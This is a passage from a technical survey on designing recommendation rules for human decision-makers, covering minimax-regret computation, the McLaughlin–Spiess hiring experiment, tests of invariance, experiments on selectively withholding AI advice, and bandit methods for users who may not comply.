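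When both treatments have the same number of patients, theory gives the exact answer, so the computed rule can be checked against it. The table compares the smallest possible worst-case regret with the worst-case regret of the computed rule after 2,000 rounds on a desktop computer.

| Patients per treatment | Exact value | Computed rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.008501 | 0.008504 | 24 minutes |
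| 250 | 0.007602 | 0.007603 | 39 minutes |
| 300 | 0.006940 | 0.006939 | 51 minutes |

The last figure is slightly below the exact value because the grid omits some states. When the groups have different sizes, no general formula is known. For 10 patients on one treatment and 20 on the other, the method puts the smallest worst-case regret on the grid between 0.032726 and 0.032727. In every test with unequal groups, the computed rule's worst-case regret was within 0.00009 of the smallest possible on the grid.

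The method can also use prior knowledge about the possible states. For example, a planner might know that the second treatment's success rate is between 0.9 and 1.2 times the first's, and have data from five patients on each. The rule that chooses the treatment with more successes, and the second one in a tie, has a maximum regret of 0.059. The computed rule differs from it only in ties and lowers the maximum regret to 0.036. It always chooses the second treatment if nobody recovered, but only 53% of the time if everybody did.

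When the data cover only one of the two treatments, the minimax-regret rule has a known formula, and it chooses that treatment with a probability equal to its observed success rate. After 7 successes in 10, the planner would choose it 70% of the time.

The main limitation is the search for Nature's best reply, because a third treatment with an unknown success rate would make the grid about a thousand times larger. There is also no general bound on the number of rounds fictitious play needs, and other researchers have constructed games in which it converges very slowly.

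### Approximate solutions with a known number of rounds

*Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with an error bound. The designer starts with a list of I rules and gives them equal weight. In each round she finds the worst state for the current mixture and lowers the weight of rules that do badly there, multiplying each rule's weight by exp(−η × its regret in that state). She then uses the average of all the mixtures. If regret is between 0 and M, she can get within any margin e of the smallest worst-case regret by setting η = e/M² and running 2M² · ln(I)/e² rounds. The method also works for other measures of loss.

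With five applicant types and three possible recommendations, there are 3⁵ = 243 rules. If regret is at most 1 and the designer accepts a margin of 0.01, she needs about 110,000 rounds. Each round is quick because she can find the worst response one type at a time. She can also stop earlier if the upper and lower limits meet.

The method is much less practical for the medical trials. Guggenberger and Huang point out that the designer can't keep a weight for each of so many rules. She could instead keep weights for Nature's million states, but the formula then gives 3.4 billion rounds to reach the accuracy that fictitious play reached in 2,000. That many rounds is enough for any problem of this kind, so an easy problem may need far fewer.

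Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of computing a nearly worst prior for Nature and then using the best Bayesian reply to it. In the example with selective and indiscriminate users, the worst prior gives selective users a probability of 1/3. If that probability is 0.34 instead, the smallest average regret is 0.132, almost the same as the 0.133 at the worst prior. But the best reply is then to advise every time, which has a worst-case regret of 0.2. The designer therefore has to compute the mixture of rules, not just the prior.

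### Training a network against an adversary

*Learning to learn from data* (Luedtke, Carone and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network as the statistical procedure. The network takes a whole dataset as input and outputs an estimate, a prediction or an interval. In the version that most resembles fictitious play, a simulated Nature generates datasets, the network adjusts its weights to reduce its average error on them, and Nature then shifts towards distributions on which the network does worse. This avoids computing the best Bayesian reply, which is often the step that takes the most computation in older methods. The trained networks compared well with standard methods in numerical experiments and on real data.

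Luedtke and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version in which each update responds to the worst distribution for the current procedure. After K updates, the procedure's largest risk exceeds the minimum by at most order log(K)/√K. The proof assumes that the risk is a convex function of the procedure and that the designer can use any procedure, so it doesn't cover a network of fixed size. A later paper, *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020), designs the network around symmetries that optimal prediction procedures must have.

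Finding the worst distribution for a trained network is a hard optimization problem in general. Luedtke and colleagues use a fine grid when the model has few parameters, and several search methods with many starting points when it has more. A search can miss the worst case, so the largest risk it finds may be lower than the true maximum. Similarly, a designer who trained a network to give recommendations might miss the human response that does the most harm when she searches for it.

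## What the hiring experiment shows, and learning the response by randomising

When a designer has never seen anyone use the advice, she searches for the most harmful response. She can also give several rules to real users and compare their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess ran this comparison with the five-type hiring task. The mistake shares in the earlier sections come from that task's control group.

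### The task and the four rules

McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) registered the design and predictions of *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* before collecting any data. Each participant made hiring decisions about the same 25 applicants in random order. Participants saw each applicant's role, while the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. They also knew how quality depended on role and type across the pool, and were paid more for more correct decisions.

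All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The published shares imply that each type had two engineers, two sales applicants and one communications applicant. The table shows their quality and what each rule recommended.

| Type | Engineers | Sales | Communications | Predictive | Triage | Complementary | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
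| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| B and C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | None | Hire | None |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Hire | Reject | Reject |

Predictive, the automation benchmark, recommends whatever is right for most applicants of a type. Complementary recommends whatever is right for most of the non-engineers of a type, on the assumption that participants will hire engineers whatever the algorithm recommends. Triage makes no recommendation where the advice might worsen the decisions of someone who uses the role well. Complementary Triage combines Triage's approach with the assumption about engineers.

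Of the 1,675 people who began the survey, about 35% failed a comprehension question at the start, and 1,083 finished. About 240 used each rule, and the rest formed the control group.

### What happened

The table gives the percentage of decisions that were correct, with standard errors in brackets. The next columns, calculated from the pool's composition, show what would have happened if participants had followed every recommendation and otherwise decided like the control group, and how well an ideal user could have done. The last two columns give good and bad hires per 100 decisions, calculated from the published accuracy and hiring rates. Of every 100 applicants in the pool, 72 are good and 28 are bad.

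| Group | Correct | If followed exactly | Ideal user | Good hires | Bad hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69.5 (0.7) | – | 76 | 54 | 13 |
| Predictive | 76.2 (0.5) | 76 | 84 | 62 | 14 |
| Triage | 78.8 (0.8) | 75 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Complementary | 81.6 (0.7) | 72 | 92 | 60 | 7 |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1 (1.1) | 71 | 96 | 57 | 4 |

The best algorithm working alone is right 76% of the time. Participants with Predictive only matched it, while those with the other three rules beat both the algorithm and the control group. Complementary was the most successful rule, although its advice is wrong on 28% of applicants, compared with 24% for Predictive.

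Complementary did better because its errors were easier to spot. Four of its seven wrong recommendations concern engineers, whom participants knew to be good, compared with two of Predictive's six. The published figures imply that participants overrode 63% of Complementary's wrong recommendations and 41% of Predictive's. They overrode correct recommendations at similar rates, 11% for Complementary and 13% for Predictive.

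Predictive raised the number of good hires without reducing the number of bad ones. Complementary raised good hires almost as much and halved the bad ones.

Participants' own decisions left plenty of room for improvement. An ideal manager without advice would hire every engineer and every sales applicant and reject everyone else. The control group hired about 95% of engineers, 60% of sales applicants and 25% of communications applicants. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that participants matched their hiring rate for each type of applicant to the share of that type who were good, a common habit that leads to worse decisions.

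The results support two of the registered predictions, that Triage and Complementary would each beat Predictive. McLaughlin and Spiess also predicted that Complementary Triage would beat both Triage and Complementary. It scored 1.3 points above Triage and 1.5 points below Complementary, and neither gap is clearly different from zero. An ideal user would have done best with Complementary Triage, but it is the hardest of the four to interpret.

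Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. They did no better with the three complementary designs than with Predictive. Participants who answered every question correctly gained more than the averages in the table. Understanding was not randomly assigned, though, so these participants may simply have been better at the task.

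### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment is good evidence that the most accurate rule need not be the best advice, but much weaker evidence for the maximin method. McLaughlin and Spiess built all four rules knowing exactly how quality depended on the role, private information that a real designer lacks. No group used a rule that the method produced.

The method recovers two of the rules from the control group's decisions, selecting Predictive for intermediate κ and Complementary for high κ. No group used the rule it selects for κ = 1. A designer who took κ = 1.7 from other experiments would have chosen Predictive and gained 6.7 points over unassisted decisions, compared with 12.1 for Complementary.

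The setting was also favourable. Participants knew the composition of the pool, the rule stayed fixed, and the session took about twelve minutes, too short for habits to form.

### Learning from randomised rules

The experiment compared whole rules, but its data can also help to build a new one. The intent-to-treat rule takes its name from medical trials that compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. The designer tries several rules f₁, …, f_K on randomly chosen cases and records the average outcome for each type under each rule:

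V_k(x) = E[Y | X = x, rule f_k].

For each type, she then adopts the recommendation of the rule with the highest average. McLaughlin and Spiess prove (Proposition 4) that this gives the best rule she can build from the recommendations she has tried, provided responses do not change from one rule to another.

In the proof, invariance gives each type x a single average outcome W(r, x) for each recommendation r, whichever rule produced it. Random assignment makes the cases under each rule comparable, so V_k(x) equals W(f_k(x), x). Any rule's value is the average of W(f(x), x) over the types, so she can choose the best recommendation for each type separately.

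Randomising replaces most of the earlier assumptions with data. The designer does not need κ or the compliance floor, and she does not have to assume that active decisions are at least as good as unassisted ones. Monotonicity is not essential either. She also avoids the selective labels problem, because she compares outcomes that actually occurred.

For example, the supervisor firm could recommend hiring every middle-band applicant in a random half of its offices. Suppose that, per 100 applicants, the offices without advice hire 50 good and 5 bad ones, as before, and the offices with advice hire 56 good and 12 bad ones. Advice lowers the result from 45 to 44, so the firm should give none on this band. The firm does not need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, because a rejection counts as 0.

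Invariance also lets the designer compare 48 rules after testing five. Across the five groups in the hiring experiment, type E received three treatments (hire, reject and no recommendation) and each of the other types received two. These treatments combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 rules. The designer learns nothing about recommendations that no group received, such as advice to hire type A.

### The experiment against invariance

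Applied to the experiment, the intent-to-treat method selects the Triage rule. The experiment tested this rule on its own group of participants, who scored 2.8 points below the Complementary group, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors.

Under invariance, only sampling error could produce this result. Either the Triage group was unlucky, or chance differences within types led the method to the wrong rule. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the method's validity depends on invariance but draw no conclusion about invariance from the gap. Their published figures allow two further checks.

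The first compares Predictive and Complementary, which give the same recommendation on every type except E. Under invariance, the whole 5.4-point gap between them would have to come from type E. That type is a fifth of the pool, so "reject" would have to be about 27 points more accurate than "hire" on it. But the intent-to-treat method chose "hire" for type E, so a group told to hire these applicants was the most accurate on them. Both results can hold only if the same recommendation on the same type worked much better in one group than in another. A mistake in the calculation by type could also explain the conflict, but readers can't check this because the paper reports the chosen recommendations without the accuracies behind them.

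The second check uses only the overall scores. Triage is Predictive without the recommendations on B and C, and Complementary Triage is Complementary without them. Under invariance, dropping those recommendations should change accuracy by the same amount for both rules. Dropping them raised accuracy by 2.6 points for Predictive and lowered it by 1.5 for Complementary. The difference of 4.1 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so if invariance held, one this large would occur by chance in roughly one experiment in a hundred.

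These checks overlap because they reuse the same participants, but together they are fairly strong evidence against invariance. As with the supervisor firm, the same recommendation also means different things under different rules. After a "hire" recommendation, a sales applicant has a 75% chance of being good under Predictive, 50% under Triage and 100% under the other two rules. Even ideal users would therefore break invariance here. Dropping the recommendations on B and C would improve their score by 8 points in the first pair of rules and by 4 in the second.

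McLaughlin and Spiess originally planned a cleaner test. They registered two more groups, one of which was to receive exactly the same recommendations as under Complementary Triage, but from a different rule that used cut-offs on the predicted probability that an applicant is good. They predicted that this group would do worse, which would violate invariance in its broad sense. The paper reports results only for the other five groups.

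Without invariance, the designer can still compare the whole rules she has tested, and here she would choose Complementary. She can use the intent-to-treat method to suggest a new combination, but she should test it on new users before adopting it. In this experiment, adopting the method's choice untested would have lost 2.8 points.

### Experiments on withholding advice

Other experiments have tested systems that advise on only some cases. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online workers each predict how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. Participants first made a prediction on their own. In one group, they then saw the algorithm's estimate only when a model trained on earlier participants' predictions predicted that it was likely to be closer to the truth than their own.

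The linear score is one minus the average distance between prediction and outcome. It was 0.560 without advice, 0.578 with advice on every case and 0.622 with the learned policy. Showing advice on randomly chosen cases also gave 0.578, so withholding advice did not help by itself, and the learned policy's gain came from choosing the right cases.

Whether the learned policy improves on no advice also depends on which errors matter. If predictions above 30% count as high risk, the policy cut the share of defendants rated high-risk among those who did not commit a violation from 53% to 23%, compared with no advice, but raised the share of violators rated low-risk from 36% to 51%.

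When the learned policy showed participants an algorithmic estimate that differed from their own, they adopted it exactly in 74% of cases, compared with 31% among participants who always saw the estimate. Part of this gap could reflect better-timed advice, but in the group that received advice at random, participants who got it less often also tended to accept it more often (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It is a problem for invariance because adding a recommendation on one case can weaken the response on all the others.

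The rule also changed what people decided before they saw any advice. Without advice, 10.5% of predictions put the risk at zero, and these were more accurate than the average prediction. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it too. Under the learned policy, 11% of predictions were zero. Constant advice can therefore weaken the independent judgement a person is supposed to add.

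*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of invariance. In this preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice under the same rules, and the advice was always sound.

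Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance on those last decisions was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%. The effect of selective advice differs between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in the second group alone is not significant. Averaged over all participants, the two effects almost cancel, so the average alone would not have shown that the regime mattered.

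The constant adviser in the experiment recommended a sound option other than the usual one on the two decisions where the selective adviser was silent, even to people who had already chosen well. Some confident participants may have reacted to being second-guessed rather than to the amount of advice. The advice was also never wrong, so the experiment can't test whether selective advice makes people better at rejecting errors, which is what κ measures.

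Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, learn when to show advice from cases that some people judged with it and others without it. They estimate the error rate in both conditions for each kind of case, and show the advice where it reduces errors most, subject to a limit on how often it may appear. If the policy shows advice whenever the estimated benefit is positive, its error rate can exceed that of never showing advice by at most

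√(share of cases with advice) × (typical error in the estimated benefit).

With advice on a quarter of cases and a typical error of 0.04, the possible loss is 0.02.

People classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always saw it. The learned policy reached about 81% on past decisions by showing advice on no more than 30% of emails. The 81% estimate assumes invariance, meaning that a person's answer depends only on what she sees in that case. It also assumes that the people who judged with advice were comparable to those who judged without it.

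Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the policy on 545 new participants, comparing it with letting people ask for advice when they wanted it. When recognising noisy images, people with the policy were right 80% of the time and those who chose when to ask were right 77% of the time. On the emails the figures were 82% and 83%, which is no real difference. Participants followed the advice on 85% of emails when it arrived unrequested and on 96% when they had asked for it. People who ask for help on a case are probably the most willing to take it, so the gap does not prove that unrequested advice is less persuasive. Still, the gain calculated from past decisions did not lead to an advantage over letting people choose when to ask.

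Learning when to stay silent can also be worse than always advising. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* describes an adviser that learns from past data when people accept advice, and advises only when that is likely to help. In simulations with users who already made the best possible use of advice and could weigh it without time or effort, always advising did better on three of the datasets. The learned policy had to estimate when users would accept advice, which was unnecessary for these users, and errors in its estimates led it to withhold useful advice.

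Every method that learns from data when to give advice has the same weakness. In the experiments in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), the learned adviser outperforms one that always gives advice when users are poor at telling good advice from bad.

### Whom to randomise

Proposition 4 assigns each case to a rule at random, so under invariance one manager could work with several rules in the same week. Without invariance, each rule affects how she responds to the others, and the trial doesn't measure what any rule would do on its own.

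Wang and Baiocchi show how a trial that gives advice on a random half of each person's cases is biased when that advice changes how the person handles other cases. Suppose a doctor pays less attention to alerts the more of them she sees. During the trial she sees half as many as she would if every case had them, so the trial overstates the benefit. If instead the alerts teach her to judge patients better, her decisions on the other half improve too, and comparing the two halves understates the benefit.

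They propose randomising people instead, into four groups. One group uses the tool throughout and another never does. A third starts using it at staggered times, and a fourth starts with the tool and loses it at staggered times. Together the groups measure both habituation and the effect of losing the tool. This design is less precise, because a hundred decisions by one doctor give the designer less information than one decision each by a hundred doctors.

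The hiring experiment avoided the problem by giving each participant a single rule. The bail trial in Dane County did not, because it randomised each hearing separately before the same judge. Wang and Baiocchi report that the trial's researchers tested for effects of one hearing on the next and found none, but the researchers warned that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

### Learning while the system is in use

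A trial gives some users a rule that turns out to be worse. In the hiring experiment, the Predictive group made 5.4 fewer correct decisions per hundred than the Complementary group. A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by trying several options and using the better ones more often as results arrive.

When people can reject a recommendation, the designer must first decide what she wants to learn. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, separates the value of making a recommendation from the value of the action it recommends. The first needs only the average result after each recommendation. The second, for two actions, takes the ratio

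(difference in average results) / (difference in how often people take the action).

In the supervisor firm's trial, advice to hire lowered the result by 1 and led to 13 more hires, a ratio of −0.08 per hire. Yet hiring the average applicant in that band gains the firm 0.2. The ratio describes only the applicants for whom the advice changed the hiring decision, and the manager had already hired most of the good ones. It equals the average effect of hiring only under homogeneity, meaning that the benefit of an action is unrelated to how people respond to advice about it. Homogeneity fails whenever people use private information well, and that information is the reason for leaving the decision to them. A firm that will keep leaving the decision to its managers should therefore learn the value of the recommendation.

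The ratio is also sensitive to error. If 60% of people take an action after one recommendation and 40% after the other, dividing by the difference of 0.2 multiplies any error in the results by five. Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, calculates the effects of actions only after the data show that recommendations change behaviour enough. Until then, it reports the full range of possible values. It also tries all the recommendations equally often until one is clearly better. In simulations, this caution made BRACE perform worse on easy problems, and its ranges were wide when people mostly ignored the advice. The method assumes that the mix of users and their responses stay the same.

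Some recommendations can be ruled out before any trial. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* does this using an upper limit on how often people deviate. For example, if that limit is 20% and every action has a loss between 0 and 1, recommending an action with a loss of 0.9 has an expected loss of at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even if everyone who deviates chooses perfectly. Recommending an action with a loss of 0.1 has an expected loss of at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, even if they all choose the worst action, so the first recommendation can be dropped. For the remaining options, the algorithm learns from past responses to which a data holder has added random noise to protect people's privacy. More noise means that it needs more records. It also relies on responses that do not change over time, and its only test used simulated drivers.

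Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, drop the assumption of a stable response. They study apps that recommend a daily treatment, such as a walk, to patients who may ignore it. Each patient has an engagement level x, which changes from day to day:

next x = a·x + b·(1 if the app recommends) + c·(1 if the patient follows) + noise.

The probability of following a recommendation rises with x. A negative b means being asked is a burden, and a positive c means following builds a habit.

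Suppose a = 0.9, b = −0.3 and c = 0.2, there is no noise, and the patient follows half of all recommendations when x is 0. If the app recommends a walk every day, she ends up following about 5% of the recommendations. If it recommends one every second day, she follows about 23% of them and walks more than twice as often overall. A short trial would not show this, because on the first day each extra recommendation seems only to help.

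Their algorithm learns a, b and c for each patient and plans ahead, sometimes making no recommendation so that engagement can recover. Simpler methods were good enough for some simulated patients, but in the worst cases their regret was two to three times that of the algorithm. The simulations drew on data from a real trial on sitting less at work, and no patient has yet used the algorithm. The algorithm requires the app to observe the patient's engagement in full every day, through check-ins that also demand her attention.
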